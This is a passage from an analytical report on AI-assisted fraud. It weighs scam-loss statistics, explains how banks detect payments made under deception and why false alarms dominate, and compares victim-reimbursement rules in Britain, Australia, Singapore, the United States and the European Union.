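Scams with a link to AI vendors received about nine times as many transfers a day as the others, and their median daily revenue was also about nine times as high, so each transfer brought in roughly the same amount. Chainalysis counted payments, not the people whom scammers contacted, so it could not have measured what share of those people paid, although The Next Web described the result as the same operation "reaching more people and converting more of them".

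The FBI's figures allow a rough comparison at the level of individual victims. These are the average losses per complaint in 2025:

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All types | $39,900 | $20,700 |
| Investment | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | $33,900 | $44,700 |

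Across all scam types, complaints that mention AI involve nearly twice the average loss. Much of the difference arises because investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up a large part of the AI category. Among investment scams alone, the difference shrinks to about 22%, and in romance and tech support scams, the complaints that mention AI involve smaller losses. The business email figure is based on only 135 complaints. These figures give little support to the idea that AI makes individual scams several times as lucrative. They don't refute Chainalysis, however, since AI could let a gang find more victims without taking more from each.

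### Tracing a 1,400% increase

Chainalysis is also the source of the claim that impersonation scams grew by 1,400% in a year. Burns Koven was describing only payments into cryptocurrency scams in which the scammer impersonates someone. The FTC found that reported losses to imposter scams of all kinds rose by nearly 20% in 2025, to $3.5 billion.

A percentage this large usually means the starting amount was small. An increase from $10 million to $150 million is 1,400% but adds only $140 million, while the FTC's 20% increase added nearly $600 million. Quoting the 1,400% without the starting or ending amount makes the increase sound larger than the FTC's.

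The Next Web's headline credited AI with having "supercharged" fraud. Burns Koven was more careful, listing AI alongside phishing services and money-laundering networks. Her main example was a campaign of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which used a phishing kit called Lighthouse. The kit supplied hundreds of templates for fake websites, and criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites in 20 days. The FTC mentions toll messages as one reason reports of government impersonation rose by 40%. So at least part of the increase came from a mass-produced kit that illustrates industrialized scamming better than it illustrates AI use, since its main features, as she describes them, don't require an LLM.

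Growth can also reflect better detection. Chainalysis first put cryptocurrency scams in 2024 at $9.9 billion and later at $12 billion, because it had identified more of the scammers' wallets. Its first estimate for 2025, $14 billion, is 41% higher than the first estimate for 2024 and 17% higher than the revised one. The 41% is the fairer figure because investigators had had about the same time to find wallets when they made the two first estimates.

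Detection matters even more for a category as new as AI-enabled scams. The Next Web reports that TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, observed an increase of nearly 500% in these scams. Scammers may have used AI far more, or analysts may have learned to recognize it in more of the scams they already tracked, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The FBI's second year of figures on AI-related complaints will be hard to interpret for a similar reason, since people who have read about AI scams are more likely to mention AI when they complain.

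Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis to governments and businesses, and Burns Koven's recommendations included using technology and data to stop payments to likely scams. This affects which figures the company has reason to publicize, though it doesn't make them false. A company that tracks dozens of categories can nearly always find one that has grown enormously. Gallup's funders have more mixed interests. They include Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, but also Meta, AT&T and JPMorganChase, which might have to pay for tougher rules against scams.

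### Data that could separate AI from other causes

Chainalysis probably already has the data for a much more convincing test than comparing gangs that buy AI tools with gangs that don't. It could track each gang's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare the change with that of similar-sized gangs that bought the same tools a year later. A gang might still buy AI because it was already expanding, so the researchers would need to check whether its income had begun to rise before that payment.

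Sudden losses of access would be better still, because gangs don't choose them. When 007TG shut down in December 2025, its customers lost a set of tools at once. If investigators could identify those customers' wallets, they could see whether payments fell compared with other gangs' and how quickly the payments recovered. Some of 007TG's tools didn't use AI, so a fall in payments would measure the value of the software as a whole. OpenAI's bans offer a similar opportunity, although a banned gang can switch to another model within hours.

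Another test would be to compare losses across countries with different languages. LLMs should have reduced scammers' costs most in languages that few scammers spoke. If AI caused much of the growth in losses since 2022, losses should have risen faster in, say, Hungary or Finland than in English-speaking countries with similar payment systems and rules for banks. Comparable countries would be difficult to find, and they would have to count losses in the same way throughout the period.

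Police could measure how common AI is in scams by examining computers from a broad sample of raided operations and recording what share of conversations passed through an LLM. This would avoid relying on victims to recognize AI, but it would miss small gangs that the police never find.

A repeat of Gallup's survey with the same wording would help show whether scams are becoming more common. With the same sample size, it could detect a change of about a fifth in the number of victims. Its estimate of dollar losses is too imprecise to detect even the 26% growth that the FBI recorded in 2025.

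## How banks try to detect payments made under deception

Most of a bank's security checks establish who is making a payment. A password, a one-time code, a familiar phone and a familiar location all suggest that the account holder is logging in. When a scammer has persuaded the account holder to pay, the account holder is the one logging in, so every check passes. Butler's February 2026 article calls this the "all green" problem, and Tresner told her it might be the hardest problem for banks to handle that year.

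The bank therefore has to infer the customer's reason for paying from little information. Bank transfers carry less information than card payments, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", the British term for an authorized bank transfer.) A card payment identifies a merchant and its type of business, while a transfer may show only a name, an account number, an amount and a short reference.

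### What a bank can still observe

Some clues are in the payment itself, such as an account the customer has never paid before or an amount far larger than usual. But a legitimate payment to a builder or for a used car often has the same features.

Behavioural detection compares what a customer is doing in the banking app with what they normally do. Seguin's example in Butler's article was hesitation just before a transfer, though a careful customer checking an account number would hesitate too. The app may also detect that the phone is on a call, or that remote-access software is letting somebody else see or control the screen. An active call is a useful clue when a scammer posing as bank staff talks the victim through the payment, but it is little help with romance baiting, where the victim may pay alone after weeks of messages.

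The receiving account can provide better evidence. A mule account may be newly opened, receive money from several strangers and be emptied within minutes. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they also look for "second-generation" mules, accounts that receive stolen money from another mule rather than the victim. But the sending bank usually can't see activity in an account at another bank, and firms still share little data in real time. One small firm said that fraudsters it had blocked came back through other accounts.

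### From a risk score to a phone call

Software combines these clues into a risk score. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a new payee is 10 times as common in scam payments as in honest ones, an unusually large amount 5 times as common, and an active phone call 20 times as common. If the three clues were independent, a payment with all of them would have 1,000 times the usual odds of being a scam, but the probability would still be only about 9%.

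Even 9% is probably too high, because the clues often occur together in genuine payments too. Customers tend to send their largest payments to new payees, such as a lawyer handling a house purchase. Banks use machine learning partly to learn from past payments which combinations of clues are unusual. One large bank told Frontier Economics that it ran 33 AI models for fraud and combined their results.

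The bank then chooses a response based on the score. It might show a warning about a particular scam at a fairly low score, hold the payment and ask questions at a higher one, and refuse the payment at the highest. In serious cases, specialist staff at some banks phone the customer to try to end the scammer's influence, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". Firms told Frontier Economics that this can take several calls, some lasting hours, and that some customers still refuse to believe they are being scammed.

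It helps if the employee knows which scam to ask about. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* presents EARS, a system that tries to identify the type of scam while the customer is still talking. In one example, a caller from a bank's fraud department asks about $500 in gift cards, and the customer says a utility company threatened to cut off the power. Customers often describe what happened from memory and out of order, so the system has to identify the scam from fragments.

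A problem with these calls is that many bank impersonation scams begin the same way, with an unexpected call about a recent payment from someone claiming to be from the bank's fraud department. One British bank now shows in its app whether it is really on the phone with the customer. The bank told Frontier Economics that this indicator, together with new detection rules, had contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported impersonation scams since 2024. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the indicator from that of the new rules, and some of the fall might have happened anyway, since losses to impersonation scams also fell across the firms in the evaluation.

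### Five thousand false alarms

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when scams are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 payments are scams, a system that catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other payments would produce 80 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments | 80 | 20 |
| Legitimate payments | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

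Only 80 of the roughly 5,080 alerts, or 1.6%, identify actual scams. The share of scams in this example is realistic, since Frontier Economics found 90 scam transactions per million on Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, in the year to September 2025. The 0.5% false-positive rate is harder to check, because firms did not give the evaluators comparable data on false positives or on how many legitimate payments they delayed.

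So about 62 of every 63 customers the bank interrupts are making an ordinary payment. They may learn to click through warnings without reading them, which the consultancy Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* calls "alert fatigue". A delay can also do damage if it holds up a company's payroll or a property purchase. Frozen accounts are worse. One consumer organization told Frontier Economics about a client who could barely leave home and relied on online banking.

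The cost of staff time depends on how staff handle each alert. If every alert led to a 15-minute call that cost the bank £10, the calls would cost about £50,800. The average scam transaction in Frontier Economics' data was £749, so stopping all 80 scams would save about £59,900. If 13 or more of the 80 customers paid anyway, the calls would cost more than they saved, unless they also prevented later payments.

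Calling to check a payment is much harder to justify for small scams. A £10 call about a £70 payment is worthwhile only if at least one alert in seven is right. One firm said prevention of small, one-off scam payments was "almost non-existent". If AI makes small scams more profitable, as the cost model suggests, banks will face more of the payments they are worst at catching.

British data show some movement in that direction. After October 2024, the number of purchase scam transactions, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, rose by more than 10%. Advance-fee transactions, including job scams, rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level, while the value of romance and impersonation scams fell. Cheaper conversations with victims could explain part of this shift, but so could the banks' controls. Some firms said scammers had started telling victims to split large payments into smaller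 ones to avoid triggering alerts.

A bank can catch more scams by accepting more alerts. One firm increased its weekly alerts by 207% in 2025 and reported that this helped raise the value of fraud it prevented by 193%. The value of fraud prevented per alert therefore fell by only about 5%, which suggests the firm had been missing many scams because it reviewed too few payments. Extra alerts must become less productive at some point, but this firm had apparently not reached it.

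Another large bank spent £3.6 million on staff to prevent these scams and reported that in 2025 it detected 53% of them by value before the payments went through. It called this a 43% increase since 2021, so the 2021 rate would have been about 37% if the increase is relative. The true detection rate is probably lower than 53%, because banks mostly learn about the scams they miss from victims, and only about half of the victims in a 2025 survey had tried to get their money back.

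### Payee checks

Confirmation of Payee, Britain's name-checking service, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they don't match. It began with the largest banks and now covers around 99% of Faster Payments. It works best when the victim intends to pay a particular person or business, such as a builder whose invoice a criminal has altered. Scammers can weaken the check by giving the victim a reason to pay an account in another name. A victim who believes that an investment firm collects deposits through an agent will type the agent's name, which is really the mule's, and the check will show a match.

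According to the trade publication Vixio, the Payment Systems Regulator concluded from the first phase that the checks had reduced accidental misdirected payments and kept scams from rising even more, but would not be enough alone. The conclusion about scams depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the checks. Frontier Economics did not evaluate the checks, and because coverage is now nearly universal, few unprotected payments remain for comparison.

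### Payment delays and how quickly victims pay

A delay gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate. Its usefulness depends partly on how quickly victims usually pay. In Kaspersky's *Gone in 60 seconds*, 56.7% of British victims of messaging scams handed over money or personal information within 30 minutes of first contact, and 12.2% within five minutes, so the figures cover more than payments. Kaspersky's *AI-powered scams impersonating everyday brands are costing consumers money and destroying trust* says the survey covered victims aged 16 to 61 in 12 countries, which leaves out older people.

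The security company's figures nevertheless fit a survey commissioned by the payments company Block. PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* reports that people make more than half of scam payments within 24 hours.

According to *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the security think tank RUSI, Mexico and Brazil have introduced cooling-off periods, a minimum time between adding a new payee and making the first transfer. A cooling-off period needs no risk score, so it catches fast scams that look normal. It also delays every honest first payment, and a scammer can get round it by asking the victim to add the account a day early.

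Indirect evidence suggests that delaying payments should help with some scams. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency was the clearest signal associated with paying. The time and effort victims had already invested seemed to keep them involved, but mattered less at the moment of payment. The findings rely on self-reports, and the paper calls for randomized experiments on cooling-off periods. Delays would probably be less effective against romance baiting, because a victim who has trusted someone for six weeks is likely to still trust them after a one-day delay.

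Britain has tried a more selective approach. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold outgoing payments for longer if they suspect fraud. One firm that introduced a "hold and release" system, along with new AI models and clearer warnings, reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast. That comparison depends on the forecast being accurate, and it can't separate the effect of the holds from that of the other changes.

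The national figures can't isolate this effect either, because the new law took effect 23 days after Britain's reimbursement rules, which gave banks another reason to prevent scams. Scam transactions fell 26%, from 122 per million Faster Payments between April and December 2023 to 90 per million in the year from October 2024. More than half of the fall in this rate came from growth in ordinary payments. The monthly number of scam transactions fell 12%, from 39,600 to 34,700, and had risen again to 44,600 by June 2025.

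Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by £73 million a year. It also points out that scams might otherwise have increased, partly because of AI tools, in which case the banks' efforts prevented more than that. British banks and regulators at least reduced losses while scammers had access to capable LLMs.

### What happens when people see or hear a warning

In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only 33% of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Three quarters doubted that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours would be effective. Their doubts are weak evidence about whether delays work, because people answering a survey are calm and may struggle to imagine how they would behave under pressure.

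Experiments are more informative, but they rarely extend to the payment itself. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested whether blind and sighted people heeded spoken warnings in naturalistic conditions, and found that they did. But the simulated scam went only as far as asking people to press 1, so the study could not show whether a warning would still work later, when the caller asked for personal details.

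*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tests AI alerts during a simulated call from a fake investigator. Participants watched the call on video in a conference room and judged whether what the caller said was part of a scam. The instructions told everyone, including the group that received no alerts, that they might see a scam. Real victims don't get that hint, so the study is better suited to comparing alerts than to estimating how many victims an alert would save.

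Two other projects test messages inside banking apps. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) ran an online experiment with warnings and more prominent calls to action (buttons or prompts that tell users what to do next). *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* is the registration of an online trial that compares general advice, advice about a specific scam and a visual warning just before the customer confirms a payment. This is the right comparison for judging tailored warnings, but the simulated app doesn't include a scammer on the phone telling the customer to ignore them.

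Banks could run much better trials themselves by randomly assigning different warnings to real payments with similar risk scores, then comparing how many customers later report a scam. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they already test different warning designs by scam type and payment size. If they published the results, along with the number of legitimate payments each design interrupted, regulators would know far more about which warnings work.

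### AI that recognizes a scam conversation

An LLM can also help the target of a scam. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes a tool that reads a message conversation and predicts what a scammer would write next. Only the user sees the prediction. If the other person's real reply closely matches it, the tool gives the conversation a high scam score. The prediction should look out of place if the other person is genuine.

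In the researchers' experiments, the tool made people substantially better at detecting scams, especially job scams. However, the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from an AI. If that is also true outside the experiments, the average improvement overstates how much the tool would help them.

The training data are another reason for caution. The researchers used ChatGPT to create 90 conversations based on real scams and invented scenarios, then generated 10 variations of each. After checking, they kept 902 conversations, 812 for training and 90 for validation. If they divided the conversations at random, most validation conversations would closely resemble some in the training set, which would make the model look better at handling unfamiliar scams than it is. Scammers can also change their scripts, and an honest recruiter's messages may look very much like a job scam.

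### Intervening before the payment screen

By the time the bank sees a payment, the customer may have trusted the scammer for weeks. The Payments Association (2026) describes a common path from a sponsored advertisement or marketplace listing to a private chat on WhatsApp or Telegram, and then to a payment. The Association represents payment firms, which would benefit if technology companies had to do more to prevent scams, but its description fits the scam operations that OpenAI and others have documented. Which?, the British consumer group, urged the government to pass an improved Online Safety Bill so that people would not encounter fraudulent content online.

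False alarms may also be a smaller problem at first contact, because scams make up a larger share of messages from strangers than of payments. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages from unknown numbers are scams. A filter with the same error rates as the bank's system above would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 5 honest messages, so 89% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 1.6% at the payment stage. But most of those 40 messages would never have cost anyone money. A first message contains much less evidence than a payment at the end of a long conversation, so the filter would probably make more mistakes than the bank's system.

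*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined about 213,000 scam texts that British phone users reported over four months in 2024. Most of those that got past the mobile networks' filters contained no link. The researchers suspect that the networks have become good at blocking scams with links, leaving texts that start a conversation or ask the recipient to call a number. A text such as "Hi, is this Anna?" could come from a scammer or from someone who has typed a wrong number.

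To detect those scams, software has to follow private conversations by reading messages or listening to calls, nearly all of them innocent, which intrudes on people's privacy. On an end-to-end encrypted app, the company carrying the messages can't read them, so the software would have to run on the user's phone. This avoids sending every conversation to a company, but users would still have to trust the software and whoever controls its updates. Labels on public posts, like those in the Ontario experiment, intrude much less.

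Banks, phone networks and platforms could also share what they know about suspicious accounts and numbers. Jones and colleagues describe technology that lets a bank check whether a new customer is on another bank's watchlist without seeing the whole list, and cite Mexico as an example. Criminals may respond by moving to firms that don't take part. A person wrongly listed by one bank could also have trouble opening an account at any participating bank. The guide therefore recommends standards of evidence for these databases and a legal way for people to challenge a listing.

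## Who must prevent scams and who bears the loss

A company's spending on scam prevention depends partly on who pays when a scam succeeds. Suppose a caller uses a cloned voice to convince a woman that her son has been arrested, and she sends $10,000 from her banking app to a mule account. Her phone company carried the call, her bank sent the money, and another bank provided the mule account. The scammer may have found recordings of the son on a social platform. Any of these companies might have been able to stop the scam, but none of them bears the $10,000 loss if the law leaves it with her.

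### Why each company may do too little

The victim's own bank has some reason to protect her, since it could lose her as a customer. The receiving bank has much less reason to, because its customer is the mule. Phone companies and platforms earn money from calls and advertisements, including some that scammers pay for, and stricter checks would also drive away honest customers.

Suppose a detection system would cost a bank £1 million a year and prevent £3 million of scam losses. If the bank bore none of those losses, it would be spending its own money to save other people's. If it had to cover half, it would save £1.5 million and buy the system. But if the system cost £2 million, the bank wouldn't buy it, even though it would prevent £3 million of losses. Splitting a loss between companies gives each a reason to prevent it, but a weaker one than bearing the whole loss would.

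Britain's experience before October 2024 fits this account. Under a voluntary code, participating firms reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while most other firms reimbursed 17%, according to Frontier Economics. The banks that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Relative to their total payments, the firms that received the most scam money received 25 to 40 times as much as those that received the least. Differences in their customers may explain some of that gap, but it suggests some firms could have done much more.

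### Britain's mandatory reimbursement

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorized payment scams. The rules are in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). The sending bank normally has five business days to pay the customer and can then recover half from the receiving bank. Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and they may deduct an excess of up to £100.

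A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who made a false claim or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. The bank has to prove negligence by showing a "significant degree of carelessness". It can't use the negligence exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer's personal circumstances made them vulnerable to the scam.

The rules don't cover international payments or money that victims send to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange before passing it to the scammer. Many victims of romance baiting therefore get no protection. Banks can also reject claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. That limit could exclude many victims of investment scams, who wait as long as 18 months on average before reporting, according to data that Frontier Economics cites from Refundee, a firm that represents victims.

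The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That percentage excludes claims that banks judged to be outside the rules. Frontier Economics reports that the share of all confirmed losses reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. That share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record claims differently and partly because they apply the exceptions differently. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none.

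The 21% fall in losses, or £73 million a year, is harder to attribute to the rules. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the new liability worked, because firms with more scams had more to lose. Some of the pattern would have appeared anyway, since a firm tends to do better after an unusually bad year, and money mules may have moved to banks with weaker controls. But differences of 25 to 40 times between firms are too large to be mostly bad luck, and firms told the evaluators that the rules had prompted or accelerated much of their investment.

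The trade association UK Finance reported an increase in scam claims in 2025, which seems to contradict the fall. UK Finance counts claims when firms close them, whereas Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen, so the UK Finance figures include many older investment scams.

The financial case for the policy is less clear than the fall in losses suggests. The policy cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million in case the policy had caused all the growth in international scams. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The calculation leaves out the distress avoided through about 34,800 fewer scam cases a year, and any growth in scams that the banks prevented.

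The rules may soon change. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The regulator is also considering the 13-month limit and how to treat some investment scams.

### Platforms and phone companies in Britain

Britain's rules require only payment firms to reimburse scam victims. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of these cases but only 30% of the money lost, while those that start with a call or text make up 12% of cases and 31% of the money. The average scam that starts with a call or text therefore takes about six times as much as one that starts on a platform. If regulators judged companies only by the number of scams, they would focus on platforms and miss many of the most expensive cases.

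Since March 2025, a separate law, the Online Safety Act, has required platforms to prevent and remove fraudulent posts by users. According to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), the government expects duties on fraudulent advertisements to follow in 2027. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. None of that money would go to victims, but a fine of that size could give platforms a much stronger incentive to prevent scams than paying a share of individual refunds would, though only if Ofcom is likely to impose it.

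Many of the phone companies' commitments are voluntary. In November 2025 leading firms signed a second charter that covers tracing suspicious calls and sharing intelligence. The Home Office says their firewalls have blocked over a billion fraudulent texts since 2022, but this doesn't show how many got through.

### Australia and Singapore: payment after a breach

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more of the kinds of business that scammers use, but victims have no general right to a refund. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, and the government designated banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms on 28 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) lists their duties as governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response.

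Most of these duties will start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from Australia's financial markets regulator, ASIC. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) says that companies that breach them will face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and that victims will be able to sue for damages.

Victims may receive compensation if a company lacked the required controls. AFCA, the national financial complaints authority, will consider the conduct of banks, phone companies and platforms together, and describes this as the first service of its kind in the world (AFCA, 2026). Otherwise, each company could blame the others and leave the victim to pursue three separate complaints. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that AFCA will start hearing these complaints in March 2027.

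In November 2025, the Australian government's plans for its scam prevention framework excluded dating apps and online marketplaces, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*. If that exclusion remains, a dating app where a romance scammer meets a victim would have no duties under the framework.

Singapore also makes compensation depend on a breach of duty, but for a narrower group of scams. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and gives banks, other payment providers and mobile networks duties against phishing (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). After a public consultation, the authorities added a duty on financial institutions to watch for fraud (Goh and Tok, 2024, *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*). A bank that has breached its duties pays first, and the mobile network pays if only it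 has breached its duties. If both have complied, the victim receives nothing under the framework.

The framework applies when a scammer steals someone's login details and uses them to take money. It doesn't cover authorized payments, so most investment and romance scams fall outside it.

### American and European rules

The United States makes a similar distinction. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, a consumer generally loses no more than $50 if someone else moves money out of their account without permission and they report it promptly. This limit applies even if a scammer tricked the consumer into revealing a passcode and then made the transfer. But if the scammer persuades the consumer to make the transfer, federal law gives no general right to a refund.

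This rule gives American banks much more reason to stop strangers from getting into accounts than to stop customers from paying scammers. As scammers move from stealing passwords to persuading people to send money, customers could bear a growing share of the losses even if the law doesn't change.

The European Union has agreed on new rules but not yet applied them. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a customer will get a full refund if the scammer pretended to work for their bank or other payment provider, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the provider. A platform that leaves fraudulent content up after someone reports it will have to compensate providers that refund the victims.

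The Parliament's economic committee approved the package on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). In *RegRally Insights* (2026), Ecovis expects the rules to apply about 21 months after official publication, in 2028 at the earliest. It adds that providers will also be liable for authorized payment scams if they failed to take adequate measures against fraud.

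### Who would bear the $10,000 loss

The table shows what would happen to the woman who heard her son's cloned voice. It assumes that she paid 10,000 in the local currency to a domestic account, reported the scam promptly and was neither grossly negligent nor vulnerable.

| Place | Who bears the loss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The victim bears up to £100 and the two banks split the rest | In force |
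| Australia | Companies that breached a duty, or the victim if none did | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| Singapore | The victim | In force |
| United States | The victim, unless her bank chooses to refund her | In force |
| European Union | The victim, unless her bank failed to take adequate measures against fraud | Agreed, expected in 2028 at the earliest |

In Britain, if her bank deducts the full excess, she gets back £9,900 and each bank bears £4,950. The Home Office describes a real case in which a woman paid the same sum, £10,000, to a criminal posing as a landlord, and her bank refunded all but £100.

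Small changes to the story would change who bears the loss. If the cloned voice belonged to an employee of her bank, the new European rules would entitle her to a full refund. If she had read out a passcode and the caller had made the transfer, an American bank would have to bear nearly all of the loss. If the mule's account were abroad, she would get nothing under the British rules. Her mistake is much the same in each case, so the outcome depends little on how careful she was.

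### Does reimbursement make people careless?

Critics of reimbursement worry about moral hazard, the risk that people might take less care if they expect someone else to cover their losses. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) calls for rules that keep encouraging consumers to take sensible steps and don't make the country more attractive to scammers. The Association represents banks that would have to pay, but its concern is reasonable. Independent Australia's opinion piece *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* argues instead that many victims already bear the cost of failures by banks and regulators.

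Frontier Economics found no evidence that the British rules had made customers less cautious. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for carelessness, and the regulator later reported 2% for the first quarter of 2026. These low rates are weak evidence that customers stayed cautious, because banks said the exception for carelessness was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

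Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey, which found that only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed. People can't rely on a refund they have never heard of, so moral hazard has probably been small so far. Low awareness also means Britain hasn't really tested what happens when most people expect to get their money back.

False claims are also hard to measure. Banks rejected 0.2% of claims, or 0.5% by value, because they had established the customer was lying. A few firms suspected false claims had risen but couldn't prove it. The true share must be higher than the proven one, but it would have to be many times higher to outweigh the increase in refunds to genuine victims.

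The £100 excess gives people little incentive to guard against large losses, and it is harsh on victims who lose small amounts. Someone who loses £10,000 bears 1% of it, while someone who loses £70 to a fake delivery fee may get nothing back. If AI makes small scams more common, British victims could bear a growing share of the losses.

Australia is considering the opposite approach. Under a May 2026 proposal, victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would receive compensation automatically, without a full investigation. This would avoid spending more on an investigation than the claim is worth, but it would make small false claims easier, particularly if people can use AI to fabricate a conversation with a scammer.

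Australia's reported losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before any of these duties applied. A country can evidently reduce scams without making banks reimburse victims, so the strongest argument for Britain's rules may be that victims get their money back, not that banks would otherwise fail to act.

### Sharing information

A bank that reports a mule account to other companies bears the cost of the report, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors. It also risks a complaint if it is wrong about the account holder. Some governments are therefore requiring companies to share information or giving them clearer legal grounds for doing so.

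In Britain, a bank that receives a scam claim must notify the receiving bank within two hours. The money may be gone by then, but the receiving bank can still close the account before another victim pays into it. Under the European deal, payment providers will have to share fraud information with each other, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*.

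The British government has also committed £31 million to an Online Crime Centre, which it planned to open in April 2026. Police and intelligence agencies would work there with banks, phone companies and technology firms, and use their combined data to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. The Home Office published its strategy before the opening, so it reports no results. The strategy also acknowledges that companies are still unsure what data they may legally share, despite a 2025 law that recognizes crime prevention as a lawful reason for sharing it.

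Information sharing has helped police raid scam centres. In January 2026, information from Meta led Nigerian police, with British support, to a scam centre that they raided within days. In July 2025, Indian police raided a call centre after working with British and American investigators and Microsoft. The callers had contacted more than 100 British victims, who lost over £390,000 in total. That is less than 0.1% of the £461 million in scam claims that UK Finance recorded on Faster Payments in 2025, so police would need to repeat such operations very often to change the national total.

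### Action against the compounds

In October 2025, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on the Prince Group network over its involvement in Cambodian scam centres. American prosecutors also unsealed an indictment against its head, and Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million. Sanctions on owners and financiers are better targeted than arrests of scam workers, many of whom are captives.

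The Home Office says that Cambodia then intensified its own campaign and that thousands of foreign nationals got out of the compounds. But these people are a small part of the estimated 300,000 or more workers, and gangs can recruit or traffic replacements. The Home Office also warns that operators relocate to escape crackdowns, and mentions a compound with dozens of workers on the Isle of Man. In July 2026 OpenAI was still reporting on a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet.

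None of these results shows that fewer people lost money, since other gangs may have taken over the business. Raids could also speed up automation. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that captive labour was cheaper than AI, but that would change if police made large compounds too risky to run.

### Which measures depend on AI

None of the rules on who bears the loss depends on whether the scammer used AI. The British rules cover these scams "regardless of the character or methods of the fraud itself", so the woman in the example would get the same refund if a human impressionist had called her. This is sensible because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and a special rule for AI scams would lead to disputes that neither side had the evidence to settle.

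AI could still affect some claims indirectly. A bank would find it harder to call a customer grossly negligent for believing a nearly perfect copy of her son's voice than for believing a badly written email.

The measures that depend on AI are mostly technical. The British government is developing a framework for testing deepfake detection tools and held a Deepfake Detection Challenge in January 2026. Such tools can't help when a person does the talking. Bans by AI companies also depend on AI, since OpenAI can only remove scammers who use its models. None of the five arrangements makes the supplier of a voice-cloning service or an LLM share the victim's loss, even when its product made the scam possible.
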